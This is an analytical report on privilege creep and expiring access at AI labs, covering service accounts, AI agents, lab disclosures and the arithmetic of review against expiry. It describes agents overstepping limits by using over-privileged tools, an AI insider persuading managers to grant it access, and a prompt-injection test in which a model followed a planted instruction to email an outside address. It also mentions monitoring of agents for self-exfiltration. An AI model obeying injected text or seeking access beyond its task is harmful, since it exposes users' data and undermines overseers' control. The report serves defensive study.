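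The easiest precaution is to check, before a run starts, whether the grant will expire before the run should finish. If so, the system can prompt the staff member to renew first. Programs that save their progress regularly can also pause when a grant lapses and continue after it is renewed, though they lose some time. Keeping a key's lifetime separate from the grant's also helps. Netflix gave its applications short-lived keys and replaced them automatically, so a stolen key soon stopped working while the application kept running. A run can likewise get a fresh key every hour for as long as its permission lasts.

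A company could also let runs that have already started finish after the grant expires. This is safe only if each run has its own permission, limited to that job. If the company instead keeps the employee's old token active, anyone with the token can still query the model by hand, even though the employee is no longer on the access list. The run's permission should end when the run does, but it also needs an end date because a run that crashes may never send a completion signal.

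## Evaluation pipelines and AI agents that hold or inherit access

A review that lists only employees misses the access that programs hold, which may be most of the access in a large organization. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that service accounts, keys, AI agents and other non-human holders outnumber people many times over.

### Service accounts that outlast their owners

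Suppose the researcher who tested a model for biological-weapons risk wants to repeat the test on every new checkpoint. She writes an evaluation pipeline, a program that sends the questions and scores the answers, and gets a service account for it that can query helpful-only models. Six months later she moves to another team, and her manager removes her personal access. The pipeline still runs every night, but nobody is responsible for its service account. Despite this nightly use, the account's access is stale unless her old team still reads the scores.

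A service account can also give access to people who are not on the model's list, because anyone who can read the account's key or edit the pipeline's code can send the model their own questions. If the list has 30 employees and one service account, and another 50 engineers can edit the pipeline, 80 people can use the helpful-only model. The researcher may still have access too if she kept a copy of the key, and the server's log would attribute her queries to the pipeline.

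*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how organizations in general create service accounts outside the process that handles employees who join, move or leave, then write the keys into code and never review the access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. These workflows are automated jobs that developers attach to their code, so they are fairly similar to evaluation pipelines. But the figure doesn't show how many of the excess privileges the jobs had once needed and how many they had never needed.

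Reviewers have even more reason to approve a service account's access than an employee's. A manager can ask an employee whether a test is over, but with a pipeline she first has to find someone who knows what it does. If she revokes access that the pipeline still needs, she may stop a safety test that a launch depends on.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing programs' access as often as people's and giving programs keys that expire within minutes. Short-lived keys don't end stale access, though, because a pipeline keeps getting new ones for as long as its grant lasts.

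### Agents that act with a person's permissions

An AI agent can have its own account or act with the permissions of the person who started it. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes that some of the company's agents have a service account for a single job, and the rest use the credentials of an employee who is accountable for what they do. Clinton warns about cases in between, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching. An agent that a researcher leaves running overnight could easily become one of these.

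When an agent uses an employee's login, the server checks that employee's account and accepts any query the employee could make. The researcher with six grants at month 18 needed only the one that let him read activations. If he lets an agent use his login to study a model's activations, the agent can also fine-tune models, publish a version for colleagues and edit the system prompt of a model about to launch.

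He may have forgotten about the other five grants, so they are less dangerous while only he can use them, but an agent may find them while looking for a way to finish its task. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, agents often choose a tool with more privileges than the job requires. In its GitHub example, one common kind of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can reach.

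An outage at Amazon in December 2025 led to a dispute over this kind of access. It affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions. According to The Stack, the Financial Times cited four employees in reporting that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro did make the change that caused the outage, both explanations could be partly right, since the role would have determined what the agent could do. Neither account suggests that the extra access was left over from earlier work.

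*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that an employee's assistant should be able to inherit the employee's rights to documents, so that the company doesn't have to write its access rules twice. Inheritance also makes staff access reviews more useful, because removing an outdated permission from an employee removes it from any agent that uses the same login.

A company can also give an agent less access than its user has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent that gets a token for one session. The token has narrower permissions than the user's, and the company can revoke it separately. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identity or inherit their user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend. OpenAI (2026) lets employees approve a coding agent's request once or approve that type of action for the session. These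 approvals end with the session, but any stale grants in the employee's account remain.

### CreepScope's measure of unneeded access

*CreepScope* measures how much access an agent has beyond what it needs at each step of a task. At step *t*, let *A*ₜ be the set of permissions the agent can use and *P*ₜ the set that the step requires. The total is the number of unneeded permissions at each step, summed over all *T* steps:

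total = |*A*₁ \ *P*₁| + |*A*₂ \ *P*₂| + … + |*A*_T \ *P*_T|

Here *A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ means the permissions in *A*ₜ that are not in *P*ₜ, and the bars mean the number of such permissions. One unneeded permission at one step adds one to the total, much as one unneeded grant held for a month added one grant-month to the researcher's total.

The total has three parts. A permission is stale if an earlier step required it but neither the current step nor a later one does. It is never-needed if no step in the task requires it. The remaining permissions are early, meaning that a later step will require them. *CreepScope* treats only stale permissions as privilege creep. A separate measure counts all permissions still usable after the task ends.

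In the paper's worked example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step requires one permission.

| When the agent has each permission | Unneeded at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Stale part | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| From the step that first needs it, with no removal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
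| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both of the first two policies, the permission to read is stale at steps 2 and 3, and the permission to change settings is stale at step 3. Waiting to give out each permission halves the total because it removes the early access. The researcher with six grants was in the second row.

The researchers then applied the measures to 12 invented workflows, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth policy, under which the agent had every permission defined for that kind of work. The table shows averages for normal runs.

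| Policy | Total | Stale | Never-needed | Early | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission | 117.33 | 13 | 91.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| The task's permissions from the start | 26 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Added when needed, with no removal | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Ending with each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the agent to the access its task requires removed all the never-needed access, which was most of the total, but left the stale access unchanged. Stale access fell only when permissions ended after each step. The 91.33 figure depends on how many spare permissions the researchers defined, so it doesn't show how much never-needed access real agents have.

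The 13 follows from the length of the workflows. Every step required one new permission and no workflow used the same permission twice, so under a lasting policy the agent had no stale permissions at the first step, one at the second, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 over *n* steps. The workflows had four to seven steps, which gives 6, 10, 15 and 21, an average of 13. The replay therefore shows that the measures work as defined, but it doesn't show how much privilege creep occurs in practice. The formula does suggest that longer tasks accumulate much more stale access. A similar task with 14 steps would score 91, more than four times the score for seven steps. Real tasks reuse permissions, so they should accumulate stale access more slowly.

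Unlike that replay, a separate live test used an AI model. Qwen2 7B, a small language model, had to read a simulated email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt after the approved reply contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12. The second message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where permissions ended with each step. The model completed its assigned work in all 24 runs.

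The nine successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because repeated runs of each setup produced the same sequence of actions. The test used one workflow, one injected instruction and a model far weaker than the agents companies now use. Clinton reports that newer models resist hidden instructions better, though not perfectly. A stronger model might have ignored the receipt, but expiry is useful because it works even when a model follows the injected instruction.

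Timing also helped, because the fake instruction arrived after the model had used its permission to send. The software checked the kind of action but not the recipient, so an instruction that arrived one step earlier could probably have redirected the approved message. Preventing that would require limiting the permission to a particular recipient.

The main limit is that the researchers supplied the expiring policy with each step's exact access requirements. A real system would have to work these out from the task, and if its estimate was too narrow, the agent would get stuck. The workflows contained no retries or alternative routes, so they couldn't show how often this would happen. The paper therefore presents the zero as an upper bound on what expiry could achieve.

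### Where the comparison with human insiders breaks down

*I'm Sorry Dave* treats both people and AI systems as possible insiders, who have trusted access and may use it to cause harm. Employees keep old permissions and also remember what they learn. An AI insider could get more access by impersonating someone, by a cyberattack or by persuading a manager that it needs the access to do its job. Persuasion is plausible because people get access in much the same way, and the agent may actually need the access when it asks. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often any of this happens.

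The comparison with staff works less well for an agent with a single task. A person's job has no clear end, but the software that runs an agent can usually detect when its process stops and remove its permissions then. This requires no awkward conversation with a colleague, and the next agent can request access within seconds, so most of the reasons managers leave access in place don't apply.

Agents without a single task are more like employees. Clinton describes agents with their own accounts that run projects over several days, and shared agents that staff can use in their team's chat channels. Such an agent may finish one piece of work and start another without its process stopping. With an end date, someone would at least have to decide whether the agent should keep its access.

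Unlike a person, an agent can also have its underlying model replaced, which can change what it does with the same permissions. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, it found the cause before any human had arrived and asked another agent, which could write code changes, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. The first agent's permissions had not changed, so an ordinary access review would have found nothing new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change of model among the events that can call for revoking an agent's access, and recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gets a new tool.

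If a company runs many short-lived agents, its staff could spend a lot of time approving the agents' permissions. OpenAI already lets a second AI agent approve some of its coding agents' requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent checking another agent gives weaker protection than a second person would, because agents trained on similar data may share blind spots. For access to an unreleased model, a company could let software approve renewals within limits a person has set, and send broader requests to the model's owner.

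### A register that includes programs

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that most organizations lack a complete list of their AI agents' identities and a clear owner for them. It recommends a register that records each identity's owner, purpose, start date, permissions, connected systems and next review date. An AI company could use one register for both service accounts and agents, as in these invented entries.

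| Holder | Owner | Permission | When it ends | What triggers an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly biological-risk pipeline | The researcher who runs the tests | Query helpful-only models | After 90 days, unless the owner renews it | The owner moves or the team stops using the scores |
| Agent doing one evaluation | The researcher who started it | Query one model | When the evaluation ends, or after three days | The agent gets a new tool |
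| Shared incident agent | The head of the on-call team | Read logs and post messages | After 90 days, unless the owner renews it | The owner moves or the agent gets a new model |

The owner should be a named person rather than a team, so that a reviewer knows whom to ask. When that person moves to another role, the company should make the handover part of the transfer. The new owner confirms that the pipeline is still needed, checks who can edit it and replaces the key, in case the old owner kept a copy. The personnel system can start this review automatically. If nobody accepts the account, its access expires on the end date.

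Several people may authorize a shared agent, and one of them leaving should not necessarily stop it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that removes that person's link to the agent. The agent remains available as long as someone else has independently authorized it.

End dates matter most for sensitive access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. Work with a helpful-only model rarely fits that description. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to revoke an agent's elevated access once its task is complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges in its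 research environment.

An engineer can find unregistered accounts by comparing the register with the accounts the server accepts. This won't reveal agents that use a person's login, because their queries appear under that person's account. If each agent session has its own token, the server can distinguish the agent's queries from the employee's, and the company can stop the agent without locking the employee out.

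## What AI developers disclose about reviewing and expiring staff access

Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's access lists, so they mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish to learn whether it puts end dates on staff access. The most direct evidence comes from two Future of Life Institute surveys that asked companies about one safeguard of this kind. A statement by OpenAI and a government order to Anthropic, both from the summer of 2026, add some detail on how access ends when a company has to act quickly.

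### Two surveys of AI companies

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai. One question was which safeguards they require when they open a frontier model to many of their own teams. Companies could tick any number of options, including restricting helpful-only models, "only granting time-bound access to staff that apply with a legitimate research need". The institute repeated the question for its July 2026 index, in which Meta replaced xAI among the five participating companies.

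| Answer to the question about safeguards | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked time-bound access to helpful-only models | 2 | 0 |
| Ticked other safeguards but not this one | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to an earlier answer (OpenAI, both times) | 1 | 1 |
| Wrote that safeguards vary from case to case | 1 | 0 |
| Left the question blank | 1 | 3 |

A tick means that the company restricts these models, that staff must apply with a reason, and that their access has an end date. The researcher with a 30-day grant for a three-week test had this kind of access. But "time-bound" access could last a week or a year, and a company could tick the option even if managers renew every grant without reading the request. The option also doesn't cover other sensitive access, such as permission to fine-tune a model or read its weights.

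An unticked box is much harder to interpret. A company that limits its helpful-only models to one small team but sets no end dates would have to leave the box unticked, and so would a company that lets everyone use them. The question also concerns broad internal deployment, whereas a careful company would keep helpful-only models at the narrower level of development access. It might have strict rules for these models but not consider them a requirement for broad deployment. A blank answer is even less informative, since the company may not want to discuss its security.

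The number of companies reporting time-bound access fell from two in December, neither of them OpenAI, to none in July. Changes in who responded can't explain the whole drop. xAI was the only December respondent missing in July, so at least one of the two companies took part again without reporting time-bound access.

That company may still have the same policy. In July, each of the three questions about internal deployment got only two answers from the five companies, compared with three or four in December. The companies seem to have become less willing to answer this part of the survey, which would explain the missing ticks even if they manage access as before. Either way, outsiders can no longer tell whether the December answers hold.

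The company that ticked other safeguards in July chose four:

- filters against misuse
- logs of all internal use, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of every internal interaction for abnormal activity
- live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs

These measures limit what someone can do with a leftover grant or help the company find out afterwards what they did, but none of them removes the grant. Logs could help a reviewer find unused grants, but 30 days of logs would show a reviewer in June only that a researcher had not used the model since May. To apply a 90-day inactivity rule, the company would need longer logs or a separate record of each person's last use. Of the two companies that reported time-bound access in December, one also reported keeping logs for at least 30 days and the other reported filters against misuse.

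Neither survey's questions on internal deployment included an option for periodic access reviews or for removing access when staff change teams. A company that reviewed access could report this only by writing it in under "other", so the surveys provide a little evidence about expiry and almost none about reviews.

The respondents probably aren't typical either. The July index graded nine companies, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey. All four received an overall grade of D- or F, while the three best-graded companies all responded. If companies with weaker safety practices also manage staff access less carefully, the survey overstates how well the industry manages it. The companies also described their own requirements, which may differ from what their servers enforce.

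An earlier disclosure by Anthropic concerns model weights, which the survey option doesn't cover. The company does not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes people with either persistent or time-limited access. It evidently used both arrangements in 2025, and it didn't treat a time limit as enough protection against a determined insider. That seems right, because someone who copies the weights on the first day of a grant no longer needs access.

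### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI answered the safeguards question in both surveys by referring to its answer about safety testing. In the December version of that answer, OpenAI said a model that had reached "Critical" capability, or was forecast to, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company released it. "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, and the company said it had no such model.

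By July, OpenAI's answer was mainly about monitoring. An AI system reviews everything internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and raises an alert when an action may conflict with what the user wanted or with company policy. OpenAI said it was paying more attention to internal deployment because a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, "not because of misuse."

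Monitoring of this kind is a poor substitute for removing stale access. Suppose a researcher moved to another team in March and still uses a restricted model in July because it refuses fewer requests. His agent does what he asks, so its actions don't conflict with the user's intent. The system might still raise an alert if company policy forbids the use, but only if it has information that his project is over, which a conversation with a coding agent rarely contains.

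The institute's July index recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". The order also matters for staff access, because approvers need the results of that evaluation to weigh the risks of granting it.

On August 18, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. The announcement followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that, among other security changes, it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", a change directly relevant to privilege creep.

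Those three words are weak evidence about staff access. They appear in a sentence about removing vulnerable shared services and strengthening the boundaries between systems, and the announcement defines security measures as limits on what AI systems can access or affect, so most of the privileges may have belonged to programs. It is also unclear whether OpenAI replaced the privileges with temporary ones or only deleted them once, which would not stop stale access from building up again.

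How OpenAI restarted its research after the incident is more instructive. It first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then examined the jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

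OpenAI kept each job off until somebody had examined it, whereas an access review often leaves an ignored grant in place. OpenAI was judging whether each job was safe, not whether anyone needed it, but the procedure probably removed some unneeded access anyway. Moving an evaluation pipeline into a more secure environment takes real work, and few engineers would do it for a pipeline whose scores nobody reads. An abandoned service account that a manager would have quickly approved could easily fail this review.

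OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still paused when it published the announcement. It gave priority to safety and alignment work. No company could pause jobs like this every quarter, though it might do so for one dangerous model or for jobs that have no named owner.

OpenAI also tied some of its rules to a model's assessed risk. It already required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for evaluations that involved tools, for models about as capable as Sol or more so. On August 7, when it determined that Astra might have Critical capability, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also requires its strictest security safeguards for jobs involving Astra because of that finding. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention doing the same for staff permissions,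 but a company could make everyone who can use a model request access again on the day the model crosses a threshold.

If the new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The equivalent for access grants would be to suspend access when a reviewer can't tell whether the holder still needs it.

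### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

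The two models were three days old and shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic knew which accounts could use the models but not which of them belonged to foreign nationals.

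A developer would face a similar problem if a legal order, a leak or an alarming test result forced it to cut off some of its own employees. It would have to know which systems count as the model, which accounts can reach them and who is behind each account. The order had nothing to do with whether people needed the models, so this was not a case of privilege creep, and the published explanation concerns customers more than staff.

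It can be unclear which models an access restriction covers. Project Glasswing's partners were initially unsure which models the order covered, according to Techzine, and some of them kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version. A developer may have many more versions internally, including saved checkpoints, a helpful-only version and copies that staff have fine-tuned. Removing a researcher from the access list for the main model may leave her with access to these other versions.

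Indirect access makes the second question harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that the controls could cover models embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes prompts or code to them. A foreign employee who uses such a tool may be using the restricted model without ever having been granted access to it. A company that relied on its access list would miss that employee, as well as the engineers who can edit an evaluation pipeline's code.

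A developer can usually answer the third question about its own employees from personnel records. It may know much less about contractors, because the vendors that employ them keep their records, and it knows least about customers. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted after the order that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. A company can remove people selectively only if it has already recorded the relevant information about them, such as their nationality, employer or current project.

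Complying with such an order requires a very accurate access list. Suppose 1,000 people at a company can use a model and 300 of them must lose access tonight. If the list misses 5 percent of those 300, 15 people can still use the model in the morning. Removing 95 percent of the access it should would be a remarkably good result for a routine review, but under a legal order each of those 15 people is a violation. The company can avoid the violations without a list by switching the model off, but then the 700 people who are allowed to use it have to stop work.

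Removing stale access beforehand makes the choice easier. If only 100 of the 1,000 people needed the model and the company had already ended everyone else's access, about 30 of those 100 would have to lose access, assuming the same proportion were foreign nationals. With the same error rate, the list would miss one or two of them. A security team could also check 100 accounts by hand in an evening, but not 1,000.

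If the company's tokens last an hour, someone removed from the list after 80 minutes could keep using the model until 50 minutes past a 90-minute deadline, unless the company also ends open sessions.

### What happened to employees' access

Anthropic has not explained how it handled its own staff's access. On June 12 it announced that it was removing access "for all users", which may or may not have included employees. In a report carried by LBC, Reuters named several senior staff born outside the United States but could not determine their citizenship. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on whether such staff would lose access. Anthropic later gave a detailed timeline of the safeguards it changed but didn't mention what employees could use in the meantime.

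A June 26 letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shows at least that the restriction on staff had legal force for two weeks. As quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter removed the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5.

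Until the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, Anthropic still needed a license to let a foreign employee use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. An access system could enforce this only if it treated the two models separately. If one group had covered both, an engineer would have had to split it, identify the foreign nationals and remove them from the Fable 5 group. Companies that grant access to "all internal models" or "the newest model" would have trouble following an instruction this specific.

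The exemption also depended on employment, since the sentence Axios quotes covers foreign national employees and doesn't mention contractors. A developer that keeps both in the same access group would have to separate them before it could confidently restore anyone's access. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", so Anthropic had to be ready to cut off a whole organization at short notice. Tagging each account with its user's employer would make this simple and spare an engineer the slow work of inferring employers from email addresses.

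Anthropic restored general access 19 days after the order, on July 1. In the meantime, most customers who were entitled to use the models had no access to them, because the company had no way to identify which customers were not entitled.

A company that has cut off everyone's access must also decide how to restore it. Reloading the old access list is quick, but it also restores all the access people no longer need. That is reasonable for customers, who pay for the service and decide for themselves whether they need it. For staff, the company could start with an empty list and have each person request access again, with a reason and an end date.

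## Whether expiry beats review in a fast-moving research organization

No published trial seems to compare automatic expiry with access reviews in a research lab, so the case for expiry rests on argument. Its four premises are that researchers often stop needing access, usually without announcing it; that reviewers lean toward keeping access; that access under expiry ends unless somebody acts; and that the holder, who has to act, knows best whether the work is over. All four are partly true, but a lab that put end dates on everything because of them could still end up with more paperwork and almost as much stale access.

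### Testing the four premises

The limited public information about the pace of work at AI companies suggests that staff can quickly stop needing the access they were given. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described a seven-week sprint in which a small team shipped a product, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost*. Anyone lent to that team for the sprint could have joined and left between two quarterly reviews. Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in French-Owen's time there, just over a year. Growth that fast brings new teams and managers, though hiring by itself adds new access grants and doesn't make existing ones stale.

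However, staff may need access for longer than a single project lasts. A researcher who tests every new model may work on six projects in a year and use the same helpful-only grant for all of them. Some needs also end on a date the company knows, such as a launch or a transfer, so a trigger can remove access then without anyone having to renew it. The premise that short projects mean short needs holds best for loans and one-off tests.

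The premise about reviewers has better support, from the low revocation rate at the telecommunications company and the experiment with students. But it supports expiry less than it seems to, because the manager who approves everything in a review often approves the renewals too, and has the same reasons to say yes. *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012) analyzes 118 interviews with staff at a European multinational. One employee recalled being asked "Why are you so difficult" after turning down requests for access, and a manager who refuses a renewal can expect the same reaction. Any advantage of expiry therefore has to come mostly from people who never ask to renew their access.

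Under expiry, access ends by default. In *CreepScope*'s tests, expiry after each step left no stale access, but only because the researchers had specified exactly what each step required. When people hold the access, someone can always renew it, and holders may do so without thinking. The most serious objection to expiry is that if everyone in a lab renews everything, they keep standing access and the lab only adds paperwork.

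The best recent evidence on thoughtless approval comes from a different setting, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Among real users, 62 percent had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

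These figures probably overstate how careless people would be about renewals. A coding agent may ask dozens of times a day, while a 30-day grant comes up once a month. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. But even testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands, so repetition doesn't fully explain the misses. A researcher renewing a grant she doesn't need also has less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, since she only has to fill in a form.

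Staff with access to a model know their own work best, but a renewal request shows only that they want the model, not that they need it. Requiring renewal ends access that staff have forgotten about, but not access they keep for convenience.

A colleague may be a better check on such requests than a manager or a central team. Engineers at the software company Segment explain in *Access Service* that a central team has limited context and may accidentally give people too much access. Segment instead built a system in which peers approve temporary access. In a lab, a colleague on the same project would know whether the test had finished, but she might soon need the same approval herself, which could make her reluctant to refuse.

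### How long a stale grant stays open

A little arithmetic shows how much thoughtless renewal matters. Suppose a lab reviews access every *R* days, and each review removes a given stale grant with probability *q*. If the need ends at a random time, the next review is *R*/2 days away on average. It takes an average of 1/*q* reviews to remove the grant, so after the first review there are another 1/*q* − 1 full intervals to wait:

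expected stale days with reviews = R/2 + R(1/q − 1) = R(1/q − 1/2)

Now suppose the lab instead gives each grant a term of *L* days, and *r* is the probability that an unneeded grant gets renewed when its term ends. The current term has *L*/2 days left on average when the need ends. Each unneeded renewal adds *L* days, and there are *r*/(1 − *r*) of them on average:

expected stale days with expiry = L/2 + L × r/(1 − r) = L(1/(1 − r) − 1/2)

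A renewal requires both a request and an approval, so *r* is the request rate times the approval rate. If holders ask to renew 60 percent of the grants they no longer need and approvers agree to 90 percent of those requests, *r* is 54 percent. If approvers agree to everything, *r* rises only to 60 percent. Expiry can therefore work fairly well even when approvers reject nothing, as long as many holders don't ask to renew grants they no longer need.

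The two formulas are the same, with 1 − *r* in place of *q*. A 90-day term and a quarterly review leave stale access open for the same length of time if holders let unneeded grants lapse as often as reviewers would remove them. Expiry does better only if terms are shorter than the gap between reviews, or if holders let more unneeded grants lapse than reviewers would remove.

| Arrangement | Chance that a stale grant ends each time | Expected stale days |
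|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review, careless reviewers | 5% | 1,665 |
| Quarterly review, reviewers as good as the students | 76% | 73 |
| 30-day term, no unneeded renewals | 100% | 15 |
| 30-day term, half of unneeded grants renewed | 50% | 45 |
| 30-day term, 95% of unneeded grants renewed | 5% | 585 |

The 76 percent is roughly what the students achieved when the software didn't preselect an answer. On these numbers, 30-day terms beat reviews that good only if holders renew fewer than about two thirds of the grants they no longer need. The 30-day terms beat the careless reviews even if holders renew 98 percent of those grants.

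The 5 percent in the top row is much less reliable, because it combines figures from two unrelated sources. It is the telecommunications company's revocation rate, 1.2 percent, divided by the share of access that specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated to be excessive at other organizations, 22.8 percent. If only 3 percent of the company's grants were unneeded, reviewers would have caught 40 percent of them, and a stale grant would last 180 days instead of 1,665.

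If the amount of stale access at a company stays steady, the combination also implies that the average need for access lasts around 16 years. Removing 1.2 percent of grants each quarter would mean that about 5 percent went stale each year, while 77 percent of all grants were still needed. Sixteen years seems far too long, so either such a company removes a lot of access in other ways, for example when people leave, or the specialists' estimate doesn't fit it. Departures also limit the 1,665 days, because that is more than four and a half years and many holders would leave a young company sooner.

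Both formulas assume that a stale grant has the same chance of ending at each renewal or review, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Suppose half of all holders never renew a grant they don't need and the other half always do. The average *r* is 50 percent, so the expiry formula gives 45 days, but half of the stale grants would last 15 days on average and the other half would never expire. Reviews have a similar problem because earlier approvals discourage later reviewers from revoking access. The formulas therefore probably understate how long the worst cases last.

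The other assumptions matter less. One is that people stop needing access at times unrelated to the calendar, which is reasonable for research but wrong if every project closes at the end of a quarter. Another is that access actually stops on the day the record shows.

### Counting the work

Short expiry terms create many decisions. A lab with 400 staff who hold six grants each has 2,400 grants. Reviewing all of them quarterly takes 9,600 decisions a year, while renewing all of them every 30 days takes 29,200. Each renewal also takes time from both the holder and the approver.

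The larger figure applies only if people need all six grants or renew them anyway. The researcher who collected six grants in 18 months needed fewer than two at a time on average. If expiry cut everyone in the lab to two grants, they would make about 9,700 renewals a year, roughly as many decisions as the original quarterly review required. If quarterly reviews also cut everyone to two grants, they would require only 3,200 decisions. If holders renew everything, the lab does three times the work of a quarterly review and removes very little access.

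Somebody also has to be available to approve requests. Coveo's *Temporary privileges as a service, a nice engineering challenge* (2023) describes a software company whose engineers sometimes have to repair live systems. Some of the people responsible would consider permanent access for the whole research and development department too risky. But if only a few people had access, engineers would have to wake the person managing it whenever they needed something. The problem is easier for a lab because most experiments can wait until morning, except perhaps in the days before a launch.

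Companies that promote temporary access tend to count its benefits more carefully than its drawbacks. The software company Temporal estimated that just-in-time access to its more than 150 cloud accounts would cut the hours of available access to 12.5 percent of the earlier total. It assumed that half of its engineers need half of the accounts for half of each day. These assumptions are generous, since Temporal says engineers rarely need most of the accounts. But the calculation leaves out the time engineers spend asking for access, and it doesn't show how much of the removed access was stale.

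### Choosing a term

The right length for a term depends on how much staff time a renewal takes and how dangerous stale access is. Let *c* be the minutes of staff time that one renewal takes, *D* the number of days for which the holder needs the grant, and *s* the minutes of staff time the company would spend to avoid one day of stale access.

Suppose someone needs access for *D* days and each grant expires after *L* days. They renew about *D*/*L* times, which costs *cD*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of one renewal. If nobody renews an unneeded grant, it stays open for an average of *L*/2 days after the need ends, which costs *sL*/2, where *s* is the cost of each day of unneeded access.

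total cost = cD/L + sL/2

A longer term reduces the cost of renewals and raises the cost of stale access. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

L = √(2cD/s)

If a renewal takes five minutes, the need lasts 180 days and a day of stale access is as bad as losing one minute of staff time, the best term is 42 days. If a day of stale access is as bad as losing ten minutes, the best term is 13 days.

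Small differences in the length of the term hardly matter. If each stale day counts as one minute, the total is about 42 minutes for a 42-day term and 45 minutes for a term of either 30 or 60 days, so a company can safely choose a round number. Large errors matter much more, with totals of 132 minutes for a one-week term and 185 minutes for a one-year term.

The hardest number to set is the harm from a day of stale access, measured in time. It might be a few seconds for a grant to chat with a release candidate and hours for access to model weights. The ideal term varies with the inverse square root of this harm, so access that is a hundred times as dangerous should have a term a tenth as long. A company that gives every kind of access the same 90 days is probably too strict with some and too lax with the rest.

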